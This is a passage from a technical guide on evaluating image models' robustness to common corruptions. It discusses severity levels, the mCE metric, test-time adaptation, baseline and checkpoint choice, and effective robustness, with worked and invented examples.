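Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this inactivity to EATA's reliability filtering, but the novelty filter's setting may be the cause. The novelty filter discards an image if the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities and a running average of earlier predictions is above 0.05. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and 0 for two with no overlap. With ten classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.32 to an average spread evenly over the classes, so the filter would discard the image.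 With 1,000 classes, the similarity would be about 0.03 and the image would pass. The inactivity may therefore be due to using this threshold on CIFAR-10 rather than to EATA in general. The study's other findings also come from a single model and dataset, so adaptation may do harm in different cells with other models or datasets.

### Reporting severity 5 alone

Some papers on test-time adaptation report results only at the strongest severity level. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* did this, following earlier work. Even Guha Majumdar and Saha, who argue for reporting results in every cell, used only severity 5 in one of their additional experiments.

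There are good reasons to report only severity 5. Doing so reduces ImageNet-C from 75 cells to 15, and from 3.75 million predictions to 750,000, which is especially useful for methods that train while they predict. It also makes results comparable with earlier papers that used the same level. Methods are easier to tell apart at this severity, since TENT led BN-Adapt by 1.86 points at severity 5 and 0.50 at severity 1. Severity 5 is also the right test for a claim that a method can rescue a badly failing model. On impulse noise at severity 5, the hardest cell in the study, the unadapted model was 27.08% accurate and TENT raised this to 66.96%.

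But a paper that reported only severity 5 from the same experiment would report a gain of 24.93 points and no harm in any cell, because all the losses were at severities 1 to 3. That gain would also be much larger than many users could expect. For a hypothetical camera with 50% of its degraded pictures at severity 1, 25% at severity 2, 15% at severity 3, 7% at severity 4 and 3% at severity 5, TENT's average gain would be about 7.8 points. If the camera also took clean pictures, the average would depend on how adaptation affects those. The table of results by severity starts at level 1, so it doesn't cover clean pictures, but the losses on slight changes of brightness are a reason to check.

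Testing only strong corruption also leaves out changes in severity over time. In the additional experiment, Guha Majumdar and Saha ran each method on 256 consecutive batches without resetting the model, cycling through six corruptions at severity 5. No method showed a sustained decline, and TENT's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.37% the first time to 76.37% the second. But when a car drives out of thick fog, a model that had just adapted to strong corruption would receive mild or clean images. The study lists streams of mixed severity among the conditions it did not test.

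A researcher who can't run all five levels could run severities 1 and 5 along with the clean images. In the CIFAR-10-C study, this would have shown four of the six cells where TENT made results worse. The resulting score wouldn't be an mCE, so its name should include the levels used, such as "mean accuracy at severities 1 and 5".

### Leaving severity 5 out

*SwordBench* does the opposite and drops the strongest level. It tests whether steering can remove the trace of a corruption from a model's internal representation. One of its scores divides the accuracy loss that remains after steering by the loss the corruption originally caused. If the corruption barely lowers accuracy, the divisor is close to zero and the score becomes unstable, which is a reason to keep only corruptions with a clear effect.

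*SwordBench* describes its selection less well. An appendix lists Gaussian and shot noise as the two corruptions kept, but a results table in the main text covers shot noise and glass blur. Listing the exact cells beside each table would have prevented the confusion.

The appendix justifies dropping severity 5 with example images in which the object is hard to see. Its chart of accuracy losses for CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, also shows the largest losses at that level. But a large loss doesn't prove that the object has disappeared. In the CIFAR-10-C study, an accuracy of 27.08% on severity 5 impulse noise didn't mean that the noise had destroyed most of the objects, because TENT recognised about two-thirds of them in the same files.

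A better check is to ask people to name the object in a sample of the images. A researcher can also train a model on that corruption and test it. If people and the specially trained model both perform near chance, the label no longer describes anything visible, and a model's errors are weak evidence of how robust it is. *MNIST-C* applied a similar criterion from the start by requiring that a person could still read the digit. Exclusion is also sound if the intended use never involves corruption that strong and the paper limits its claim to that use.

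In either case, the decision should come before the comparison of methods and apply to all of them. Printing the excluded results in an appendix is safer still, because readers can then see whether the exclusion changed the ranking, as it did in the invented example with Models A and B. Leaving out a whole level can also discard usable images. Severity 5 noise may hide an object that is still visible at severity 5 brightness, so checking visibility for each corruption is more precise than applying one rule to the whole level.

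Sometimes researchers can correct the label instead of discarding the image. Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, tested models that count the people in a photograph. Seven of their 23 corruptions change the geometry or hide part of the scene, for example by cropping it, so some people disappear. Hasan and Peng removed those people from the correct count. Let *f* be the fraction of people removed and *MAE* the mean absolute error, the average size of the counting mistake. The adjusted error is then

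$$\text{MAE}^{\text{kept}}=\frac{\text{MAE}}{1-f}$$

Suppose cropping removes 10% of the crowd and the average error is then 18 people. Dividing by the fraction of the crowd that remains gives an adjusted error of 18/0.9 = 20. Without this adjustment, a corruption could appear easier only because it left fewer people to count. The adjustment suits counting better than classification, because an image that has lost its only object has no correct label.

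### Levels are not a common scale

Severity 3 for one corruption isn't comparable to severity 3 for another. Each level is a preset for one corruption, such as blur width or JPEG quality, and these settings have no shared unit. The CE adjusts for a corruption's overall difficulty but doesn't make its individual levels equivalent to another corruption's.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, found large mismatches between levels in vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. Their benchmark has 133 settings: 42 corruptions at three levels each (low, mid and high) and seven on-or-off changes, such as turning the picture upside down. They tested 11 models from four families and based their main results on nine of them. They sampled 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which depends heavily on the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro,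 which has professional-level questions that rely more on reasoning.

On MMBench, low glass blur cost the nine models an average of 8.1 percentage points. High brightness reduction, which multiplies the brightness by 0.1, cost only 1.6. (An appendix gives the three Qwen models alone an average loss of 3.99 points on high brightness reduction. That is hard to reconcile with 1.6 for all nine, as it would leave the other six with an average loss of about 0.4. Even 3.99 is well below the 6.96 points that the Qwen models lost on low glass blur.)

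The table gives the average loss on MMBench, in points, for two families of models.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL: low | mid | high | InternVL3.5: low | mid | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.31 | 13.05 | 28.65 | 3.83 | 17.55 | 30.56 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.78 | 6.02 | 25.32 | 0.78 | 7.94 | 26.30 |
| Zoom blur | 0.55 | 4.65 | 10.94 | 1.60 | 7.23 | 13.36 |
| Shot noise | 0.55 | 2.19 | 5.12 | 3.28 | 5.98 | 12.39 |
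| JPEG compression | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Glass blur | 6.96 | 5.59 | 4.10 | 9.81 | 8.28 | 7.11 |

Losses at the high level range from 0.31 points to more than 30. Upsampling, which enlarges the picture by interpolation, causes small losses at the low level and very large ones at the high level, while JPEG compression has little effect at any level. The levels are still somewhat informative. Across all nine models and 42 corruptions, 80% of the results at the low level showed a loss of at most 1 point, compared with 25% at the high level (calculated from the published counts).

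Glass blur shows the opposite pattern, with the largest loss at the lowest level. Gemma, a model from another family, also loses less as severity rises, with losses of 10.7, 8.2 and 5.5 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest that displaced pixels disrupt the small patches into which these models divide an image. That might explain why glass blur is harmful, but not why a stronger version does less harm. The benchmark's parameter list gives only one value for glass blur, the width of the blur, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3. If the pixels move equally far at every level, a wider blur may smooth over the displacement, which could make the "high" images easier for a model to read.

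To measure how often such reversals occur, Saxena and colleagues compared the accuracy losses at the three levels for every model and corruption. Writing Δ for the loss, they counted a violation whenever

$$\Delta_{low}>\Delta_{mid}\quad\text{or}\quad\Delta_{mid}>\Delta_{high}$$

They found violations in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. If the order of the three losses were random, with no ties, five of the six possible orders would be violations, or 83%. Spearman's rank correlation between level and loss, which is 1 if the loss rises with every level and −1 if it falls with every level, averaged 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro. Severity thus predicts the loss better than chance on both tests, but only weakly on MMMU-Pro.

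These rates probably overstate how often a stronger corruption is really easier. A difference of one question is enough for a violation, and one question is worth 0.12 points on the MMBench sample and 0.19 on the MMMU-Pro sample. Many of the losses at the low level are close to zero, so their order can easily be due to chance. A different sample of questions could reverse a small difference. Saxena and colleagues argue that the violations reflect true model behaviour because they fixed the random seeds, but fixed seeds remove the randomness in the corruptions, not in the choice of questions. The paper's definition of a violation also varies, since the main text excludes ties but the caption of the results table implies that they count. A consistent reversal of several points, as with glass blur, is much stronger evidence than the overall rate that a stronger corruption can be easier.

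Hasan and Peng write that their three levels "do not imply equal perceptual strength or counting difficulty across corruption types". Their results for 26 models on four datasets support this. Averaged over the three levels, far-field defocus, which blurs the distant part of a scene, raised the counting error by 98.75% relative to clean images. Gaussian noise raised it by 81.52%, and a cast shadow by only 11.50%. A ranking like this depends on the presets as well as on the models. A darker shadow or a milder defocus could change the order, so the finding that defocus is the most harmful corruption applies only at the chosen strengths.

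Careful calibration can at least give each severity level a meaning. For some corruptions, Hasan and Peng used the controls of a real camera or video encoder, such as an exposure multiplier. They kept rain and snow within the range of contrast, brightness and colour in photographs of real bad weather. For effects that depend on the size of people in the picture, they scaled the strength to the typical distance between neighbouring heads. As an invented example, suppose motion blur extends over half that distance. The blur would be 5 pixels long in a dense crowd with heads 10 pixels apart, and 30 pixels in a sparse crowd with heads 60 pixels apart. A fixed blur of 30 pixels would smear three heads together in the dense crowd, although both images would have the same severity label.

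### Continuous severity

A different approach replaces the presets with a continuous scale based on what people can see. The researcher applies each corruption at many strengths, then uses an image-quality measure to estimate how much visible information each picture has lost. This gives every image a value *v* between 0, for the original picture, and 1, for a picture with nothing recognisable left. Plotting accuracy against *v* produces a curve *a(v)* for each model, and the area under the curve summarises it:

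$$\bar a=\int_0^1 a(v)\,dv$$

If severity 3 JPEG compression removed 20% of the visible information in a picture and severity 3 fog removed 60%, a table by severity would still put them in the same row. On the continuous scale, the researcher would compare the two corruptions at the same *v*.

People can also take the same test on the same images, which gives a human accuracy curve to compare with the model's. If people still recognise an object that the model misses, the model has clear room for improvement, but if both fail, the image may contain too little information for anyone. This comparison addresses the concern that severity 5 images are unrecognisable, without excluding them by an arbitrary cutoff between two levels.

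The method relies on an image-quality measure, which only approximates human vision and may weight damage to the background as heavily as damage to the object. The area under the curve weights every value of *v* equally, which is no more realistic than weighting five levels equally. The researcher also needs enough images at each strength. With ten intervals of 1,000 images each, the standard error of an accuracy can be as large as 1.6 percentage points. The results aren't comparable with ordinary ImageNet-C scores, so a paper that uses a continuous scale may still need results at the standard levels.

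### How to present the results

For most papers, a small chart of accuracy against severity is enough, with one curve per model and a table of the underlying numbers. If the corruptions behave differently, each needs its own panel, because an average curve would hide a reversal like the one for glass blur. The steps between severity levels aren't equal, so a sharp drop from severity 3 to severity 4 may only mean that the preset changed more between those levels.

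The curve should start with clean accuracy as level 0. This shows whether a method lowers accuracy on clean images, and whether a model that looks robust was already inaccurate on them. A nearly flat curve like Model B's, with errors from 26% to 34%, could come from a model that already gets about 25% of clean images wrong. For ImageNet-C's stored files, the step from level 0 to level 1 includes the effect of the light JPEG compression as well as the named corruption. Testing the model on clean images with the same compression would separate the two effects.

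A horizontal line should mark chance level, which is 10% accuracy for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for ImageNet. When two models both score close to that line, the test is too hard to show whether one is more robust than the other. For vision-language models, accuracy without the picture is often a better lower limit than chance. Qwen3-VL-4B scores 31.5% on MMMU-Pro with clean pictures and 24.4% with none (calculated from the results of Saxena and colleagues), while random guessing among the ten options would give 10%. If a corruption lowers its score to 24%, the picture no longer helps, even though the score is still far above chance.

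Finally, the paper should publish the parameters for each level, with their units and direction. Saxena and colleagues do this for all 42 graded corruptions. Their brightness factors are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and their shot-noise settings are 25, 10 and 5, where a lower number means more noise. They reuse the names of ImageNet-C corruptions but set the strengths independently, so their "high" doesn't correspond to severity 5. With these parameters, another group can reproduce the images or work out where the levels of two benchmarks overlap.

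## Choosing the models to compare

The size of a gain in corruption accuracy depends on the comparison model as much as on the new one. The augmentation method AugMix lowers ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 68.4. But in Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 results, an ordinary ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50 with almost the same number of parameters, already had an mCE of 68.2. If a paper applied a new augmentation to ResNeXt-50 and compared the result with an ordinary ResNet-50, the gain attributed to the augmentation would include the effect of changing the network.

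The maintainers of ImageNet-C invite leaderboard entries that use ResNet-50. They note on their project page that other backbones can do better, and that an ordinary ResNeXt-101 has an mCE of 62.2. That is lower than the 64.9 of a ResNet-50 trained with both AugMix and stylized images.

Using the same backbone doesn't guarantee the same starting point, though. According to the project page, the ResNet-50 of Lopes and colleagues had an mCE of 80.6 before they applied their method. A reader who compared their result with the usual 76.7 would understate the gain by 3.9 points. (The version of their paper discussed earlier has 75.3 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on the stored files, which matches neither figure.)

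### One name, many models

A backbone's name describes how a network's layers fit together but doesn't identify its weights, which depend on the training images, the augmentation, the length of training and much else. The survey discussed above, later retitled *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023), lists several checkpoints under the same backbone names. The table shows six of them from the September 2024 version, with AlexNet as the reference model. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches should influence each other. BiT-50 is a convolutional network similar to ResNet-50.

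| Name | Training before or alongside ImageNet | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-50 | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 73.63 | 47.26 | 70.62 |
| BiT-50 | Distilled from a larger model | 82.82 | 58.45 | 52.79 |
| ViT-B/16 | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 78.02 | 51.35 | 61.77 |
| ViT-B/16 | Pre-trained on WIT-400M | 85.11 | 60.04 | 50.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | Pre-trained on LAION-2B | 85.19 | 60.25 | 50.32 |
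| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B, then ImageNet-12k | 85.79 | 63.69 | 46.02 |

ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-12k are larger versions of ImageNet, while WIT-400M and LAION-2B are web collections of images with text. Distillation trains a network to imitate the outputs of another. The two BiT-50 checkpoints have the same number of parameters, but their mCEs differ by almost 18 points, more than twice the gain from AugMix on ResNet-50. (The first row isn't quite consistent, since an mCE of 70.62 normally goes with a corrupted accuracy of about 44%. The gap between the two checkpoints is large by either measure.)

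The name "ViT-B/16" alone therefore leaves an uncertainty of about 16 mCE points. A paper needs to give the weights file and its source, the training data, the image resolution, and the clean accuracy that the researchers measured themselves. Measuring clean accuracy takes only one pass over the validation images and often exposes a mismatch. If two papers report clean accuracies several points apart, they almost certainly used different weights or prepared the images differently.

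### The ResNeXt-50 disagreement

Not naming a checkpoint can cause a lot of trouble when comparing models, as with ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich found ResNeXt-50 clearly better in 2019, but in the survey it is slightly worse.

| Results | Reference model | ResNet-50: clean accuracy (%) | ResNet-50: mCE | ResNeXt-50: clean accuracy (%) | ResNeXt-50: mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
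| Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019 | AlexNet | 76.1 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 68.2 |
| Survey, 2023 version | ResNet-18 | – | 91.17 | – | 92.45 |
| Survey, 2024 version | AlexNet | 80.09 | 67.98 | 79.66 | 69.75 |

The reference model can't explain the reversal by itself, because the 2024 version went back to AlexNet as the reference and ResNet-50 still came out ahead.

The ResNet-50 in the 2024 version is 4 points more accurate on clean images than the one from 2019, so it must have different weights or a different test procedure. ResNeXt-50 gained only 2.6 points, and DenseNet-161 gained nothing (77.1% both times). DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 also outperformed ResNet-50 in 2019 but did worse than it in the 2023 version. The simplest explanation is that the survey used a newer, better-trained ResNet-50, which overtook several networks at once.

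This doesn't explain why ResNeXt-50's mCE rose slightly, from 68.2 to 69.75, even though it also became more accurate on clean images. Separately, dividing ResNeXt-50's 2019 mCE by ResNet-18's 84.7 gives about 81, far from the published 2023 score of 92.45. The same kind of calculation did reproduce ResNet-50's 91.17, but that may have been a coincidence.

The two versions of the survey are also inconsistent with each other. If only the reference model had changed between them, dividing any model's 2024 score by its 2023 score would give roughly the same number, the mCE of ResNet-18 against AlexNet. The result is 75 for ResNet-50 but 52 for VOLO-D5, a large transformer, so the checkpoints, the test images or the calculation must also have changed.

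Wang and colleagues don't name the checkpoints they compared, and readers can't determine the cause of the reversal from the published numbers. Each result ranks only one pair of trained models, so neither shows which of the two architectures is more robust.

### Gains that depend on the backbone

A method can also help one backbone much more than another. A modern training recipe may already include similar augmentation, which leaves the method less to add. The method may also rely on a component that only some networks have. For example, BN-Adapt, which re-estimates batch-normalization statistics in the experiments on severity, does nothing for a standard vision transformer, which has no such statistics.

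The survey lists results for this technique from Benz and colleagues (2021). The table shows them next to the 2019 scores for the same backbones without adaptation. All the scores use AlexNet as the reference.

| Backbone | Ordinary mCE, 2019 | Adapted mCE, 2021 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.7 | 73.7 | 11.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 64.9 | 11.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 66.4 | 57.4 | 9.0 |
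| ResNeXt-101 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 4.0 |

Someone who had tested only ResNet-50 would expect a gain of about 12 points on ResNeXt-101 but might get 4. However, the last column subtracts one group's results from another's, which is valid only if both groups used the same checkpoints. If the ResNeXt-101 from 2021 was weaker than the one from 2019, the true gain was larger than 4 points. Only an unadapted score from the same experiment would show the true gain, so researchers should test the comparison model themselves instead of copying its score from an earlier table.

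The evidence that the technique helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps. In 2020, researchers tried it on 25 popular models and found consistent improvements.

The backbone can also matter more than the method. The survey lists supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent images of the same class similarly, at 67.2 on ResNet-50 and 50.6 on the much deeper ResNet-200. This difference of 16.6 points is about twice the 8.4-point spread among the four ResNet-50 entries that use AugMix, stylized images or AutoAugment (64.9 to 73.3). A ranking of methods that mixes backbones therefore largely reflects differences between the backbones.

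### Separating robustness from clean accuracy

If a method raises clean accuracy by 2 points and corrupted accuracy by 4, it may have produced a better classifier without making it any more robust than other classifiers of that quality. The relative mCE is one way to correct for this. Taori and colleagues took a different approach in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, their 2020 paper. They asked how accurate a model is on the harder images compared with ordinary models of the same clean accuracy, and they called the difference effective robustness:

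$$\rho(f)=a_{corr}(f)-\beta\left(a_{clean}(f)\right)$$

Here $a_{clean}$ and $a_{corr}$ are the model's accuracies on clean and corrupted images, and β is a line that predicts corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy, fitted to models trained without any robustness method. Researchers often fit the line after transforming each accuracy *a* to log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), because a straight line in the raw percentages would eventually predict accuracies above 100%.

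Suppose ordinary models with 70% clean accuracy have 35% corrupted accuracy, and those with 80% have 50%. The line through these two results rises by 1.5 points of corrupted accuracy for every point of clean accuracy. The comparison model lies on the line, with 74% clean and 41% corrupted accuracy. The new method raises these to 78% and 52%, a raw gain of 11 points in corrupted accuracy. The line predicts 47% at 78% clean accuracy, so 6 of the 11 points are expected from the higher clean accuracy, and the other 5 are the effective robustness.

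Some differences in corruption error clearly don't come from clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested two networks that process an image at several scales in parallel, a Multigrid network and MSDNet. Both had a clean error of 24.6%, slightly worse than ResNet-50's 23.9%, but their mCEs were 73.3 and 73.6, about 3 points better than ResNet-50's. Readers need to see both clean error and mCE in such cases.

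Effective robustness needs to be reported alongside clean and corrupted accuracy, because a less accurate model can score higher on it. In the invented example, a model with 66% clean and 36% corrupted accuracy would have an effective robustness of 7 points, since the line predicts 29%. That is higher than the new method's 5 points, although the model is less accurate than even the comparison model on both kinds of image.

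A more basic objection is that the score depends on which models the line is drawn through. For example, the last ViT-B/16 in the table of checkpoints has 85.79% clean accuracy and 63.69% corrupted accuracy. The next table shows its effective robustness relative to two different lines, each drawn through two other models in the survey.

| Models that define the line | Clean → corrupted accuracy (%) | Prediction at 85.79% | Effective robustness |
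|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, pre-trained on LAION-2B | 85.19 → 60.25; 86.29 → 61.86 | 61.1 | +2.6 |
| Swin-B and Swin-L, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 84.71 → 65.01; 85.83 → 67.31 | 67.2 | −3.5 |

The same model can appear more or less robust than expected, depending on which models are used to fit the line that predicts its robustness. Two models are far too few for a real fit. A line through dozens would be more stable, but it would still depend on which models the researcher counted as ordinary. That choice was easy when nearly all models were trained on ImageNet alone, but it is much harder now that pre-training datasets differ so widely. A paper that reports effective robustness should list the models used to fit the line, plot them, and check whether the sign of the result stays the same after a reasonable change to the list. It should also avoid extending the line beyond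 the range of those models' clean accuracies.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

It has been hard to settle whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, largely because researchers rarely train the two in the same way. Wang and colleagues describe conflicting findings. In one comparison, vision transformers were about as robust to common corruptions as ResNets. In another, they were more robust than BiT, and the researchers credited self-attention, the mechanism by which patches influence each other. A third group made convolutional networks more robust by dividing images into patches as transformers do, which suggests that at least some of the advantage isn't specific to self-attention.

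Transformers take the top places on ImageNet-C in the survey's own tables, but the tables also show why such a result is hard to interpret. The four models below have nearly the same number of parameters, and all were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes.

| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
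| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 | 78.02 | 51.35 | 61.77 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 88.6 | 85.52 | 63.17 | 47.14 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 87.8 | 84.71 | 65.01 | 44.72 |
| BEiTv2-B | Transformer | 86.5 | 86.09 | 70.76 | 37.51 |

A paper that compared ConvNeXt-B with ViT-B/16 would find the convolutional network almost 12 points more accurate on corrupted images. If it used BEiTv2-B instead of ViT-B/16, it would find the transformer 7.6 points more accurate, even though both comparisons match the models in size and pre-training dataset. The three transformers differ by up to 19 points, so factors other than the broad type of architecture matter a great deal. BEiTv2-B, for example, was trained to predict abstract representations of hidden image patches before it was trained on any labels.

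Matched training is meant to isolate the effect of architecture by giving both networks the same images, augmentation, number of epochs and resolution. This still isn't neutral, because a recipe developed for one kind of network may suit the other badly. It is fairer to train both architectures with both recipes. The numbers in this invented example are accuracies on corrupted images, in per cent.

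| | Older recipe | Newer recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 46 | 58 |
| Transformer | 43 | 60 |

The newer recipe adds 12 points to one network and 17 to the other. Under the same recipe, the two architectures differ by only 2 or 3 points, and which one is ahead depends on the recipe. A paper that compared the convolutional network under the older recipe with the transformer under the newer one would report a 14-point advantage for transformers.

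The same reasoning applies to any method under test. Hendrycks and Dietterich, for instance, fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 for five epochs on images with equalised local contrast, and its mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5. A control network trained for five extra epochs on ordinary images would show how much of the 2.2-point drop came from longer training. Methods that use a larger model as a teacher or add more images need similar controls, since either can raise accuracy on corrupted images on its own.

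### Unequal access to the test images

Two models can share a backbone and a checkpoint and still compete on unequal terms, because one of them adapts to the test images. With re-estimated normalization statistics, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 64.9 in the results of Benz and colleagues. That beats AugMix's 68.4, although the adapted network needed no retraining and AugMix needed a full training run. (Another group obtained 62.2 in 2020 with the same basic technique. Details such as the number of images per batch can affect the result, so "adapted ResNet-50" is no more precise a description than "ResNet-50".)

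The adapted network uses statistics computed from a whole batch of test images, information that the AugMix network lacks. On ImageNet-C, the images in a batch usually share one corruption and severity level, which makes these statistics especially informative.

Adapted results are worth reporting alongside ordinary ones because many deployed systems receive a stream of unlabelled images from the same camera in the same weather, and could use them to adapt. A benchmark that forbids adaptation underestimates how robust a model would be in such a system. Adapted results can also change how useful a method looks, as in this invented table of mCEs.

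| Model | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76 | 65 |
| Network with the new method | 68 | 62 |
| Gain from the method | 8 | 3 |

The new method gains 8 points for users who must classify single images, but only 3 for users who can adapt the network. The second group might not find the retraining worthwhile, so reporting only the first column would oversell the method to them. Comparing 76 with 62 would combine the gain from the method with the gain from adaptation.

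The two settings still belong in separate columns and separate rankings. Wang and colleagues note that one image isn't enough to estimate representative statistics, so a phone app that receives an occasional photograph can't use the technique in this form. Adaptation also isn't always safe. *RDumb* (2023) tested adaptation methods on a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions, in which each image has two corruptions. The benchmark uses three settings each for starting accuracy, speed of change and random seed. All the existing methods in the test eventually did worse than a pre-trained model that never adapted, so the unadapted score isn't a lower limit on what a user of an adaptive model will get. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no such decline, but their stream had only one corruption at a time.

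Results for adapted models should include the batch size, whether batches mix corruptions, and when the model is reset to its original weights. A method that updates the model's weights should also be compared with BN-Adapt, because re-estimating the batch-norm statistics alone may provide most of the gain, as it did for EATA on CIFAR-10-C.

### A minimum set of models

A paper that proposes a robustness method needs at least these comparisons:

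1. **The same checkpoint with and without the method.** If the method needs training from scratch, the comparison model should have the same data, number of epochs, resolution and tuning effort. Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much the result varies by chance.
2. **A simple augmentation baseline on the same backbone.** AugMix is a reasonable choice for ImageNet. If a complicated method can't beat it under the same training budget, a gain over the ordinary network is of little practical interest.
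3. **A strong current model.** In the survey's 2024 version, BEiTv2-L has an mCE of 28.59, so lowering a ResNet-50 from 68 to 60 doesn't produce the most robust model available. The method may still be valuable for small devices. If the strong model had web-scale training, the paper should say so.
4. **At least two unlike backbones.** ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are too similar to show that a method works generally. A convolutional network and a transformer make a better pair, each with its own comparison model and augmentation baseline.

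With two backbones, the comparison includes seven models: an ordinary, an augmented and a new-method version of each backbone, plus the strong current model. Testing all seven on the full ImageNet-C grid takes 26.25 million predictions. Researchers without enough compute for that can reduce the number of images per cell, using the same images for every model, before they drop the second backbone or the augmentation baseline.

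## What an average score keeps and what it hides

Testing seven models on the full ImageNet-C grid produces 525 error rates, 75 for each model. To compare the models, a researcher has to reduce each model's 75 rates to a few numbers. Two reasonable ways of doing this can rank different models first because they weight mistakes differently.

### How much each error counts in the mCE

The CE divides a model's summed error on one corruption by the reference model's summed error. With *R* for the reference model, the same formula can be written as a weighted average of five ratios, one for each severity level:

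$$CE_f(c)=\sum_{s=1}^{5}w(c,s)\,\frac{e_f(c,s)}{e_R(c,s)},\qquad w(c,s)=\frac{e_R(c,s)}{\sum_{t=1}^{5}e_R(c,t)}$$

The weights are proportional to the reference model's error, so the severe levels count for more. If the reference errs on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of images at the five levels (invented numbers), severity 5 gets 90/350, or 26%, of the weight and severity 1 gets 14%. However, one percentage point of raw error adds the same amount to the CE at every level.

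The mCE then averages the 15 CEs with equal weights. Let $\bar e(c)$ be a model's mean error on corruption *c* over the five levels:

$$mCE_f=\sum_{c}\frac{1}{15\,\bar e_R(c)}\,\bar e_f(c)$$

The mCE is therefore a weighted sum of ordinary error rates, in which a corruption counts for more if the reference model makes fewer errors on it. The next table shows the share of the total weight that some of the corruptions carry per point of error. The AlexNet shares are calculated from the exact errors printed in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), and the ResNet-18 shares from those errors and that network's 2019 CEs.

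| Corruption | Plain average (%) | mCE, AlexNet as reference (%) | mCE, ResNet-18 as reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 6.7 | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| JPEG compression | 6.7 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| Elastic transformation | 6.7 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Pixelation | 6.7 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Fog | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Impulse noise | 6.7 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

A point of error on brightness counts 1.6 times as much toward mCE as a point on impulse noise when AlexNet is the reference, and 2.2 times as much when ResNet-18 is. Suppose one method lowers the error by 10 points on each of the three noise corruptions, and another lowers it by 10 points on each of brightness, elastic transformation and JPEG compression. Both lower the plain average by 2 points, but the first lowers the AlexNet-based mCE by 2.2 points and the second by 3.3.

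The AlexNet-based weights adjust for the difficulty of each corruption, which is a defensible aim, but they come from the mistakes of a single network. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not intend them as real-world frequencies, which the definition of corruption robustness uses. Read as frequencies, the weights would imply that brightness changes are 1.6 times as common as impulse noise.

### The reference model can decide the ranking

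Hendrycks and Dietterich's remark that "any baseline will do" has limits, as a hypothetical example with two corruptions shows. Model A has an error rate of 20% on the first corruption and 60% on the second, while Model B has error rates of 30% and 48%.

| Reference model's errors | Model A | Model B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | (0.50 + 0.75)/2 = 0.625 | (0.75 + 0.60)/2 = 0.675 | A |
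| 80% and 60% | (0.25 + 1.00)/2 = 0.625 | (0.375 + 0.80)/2 = 0.5875 | B |
| 100% and 100% | (0.20 + 0.60)/2 = 0.40 | (0.30 + 0.48)/2 = 0.39 | B |

Model A is 10 points better on the first corruption and 12 points worse on the second. If the reference's error rates on the two corruptions are *r₁* and *r₂*, A has the lower score when *r₂* is more than 1.2 times *r₁*, because 10/*r₁* is then greater than 12/*r₂*. Halving both rates would double every score but leave the order unchanged, since the order depends only on the ratio between them.

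If one model has a lower error than another on every corruption, it ranks higher whichever reference model is used. In the 2019 results, this is true of ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 network with batch normalization: ResNet-50 has the lower error on all 15 corruptions. The seven networks in the main 2019 table also keep their order if ResNet-18 replaces AlexNet as the reference (calculated from the rounded CEs). Models with close scores are more likely to change order. The Multigrid network, DenseNet-121 and MSDNet have mCEs of 73.3, 73.4 and 73.6, and a different reference could easily reorder them. Checking this would require their errors on each corruption.

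### Why scores from different papers don't line up

ResNet-50's two published mCEs are relative to different reference models. The 76.7 from 2019 means ResNet-50's error is about 23% below AlexNet's, averaged over the corruptions, while the 91.17 from Wang and colleagues means it is about 9% below ResNet-18's.

The size of a reported gain also depends on the reference network. If a method lowers a network's error by 5 points on every corruption, the plain average falls by 5.0 points, the AlexNet-based mCE by 6.5 and the ResNet-18-based mCE by 7.7 (calculated as for the table of weights). A paper that used ResNet-18, the stronger reference, would report the largest number for the same improvement.

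Naming AlexNet isn't quite enough either, because its errors on images corrupted in memory may differ from its errors on the stored files. Fischer and Alemi took their AlexNet errors from an earlier paper, and they note that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C. The 15 divisors take up one line in an appendix, and a reader can use them to recover the model's error on each corruption from its CEs. Fischer and Alemi also print the plain average beside the mCE. One of their ResNet-50 networks has an average error of 61.5% and an mCE of 77.7.

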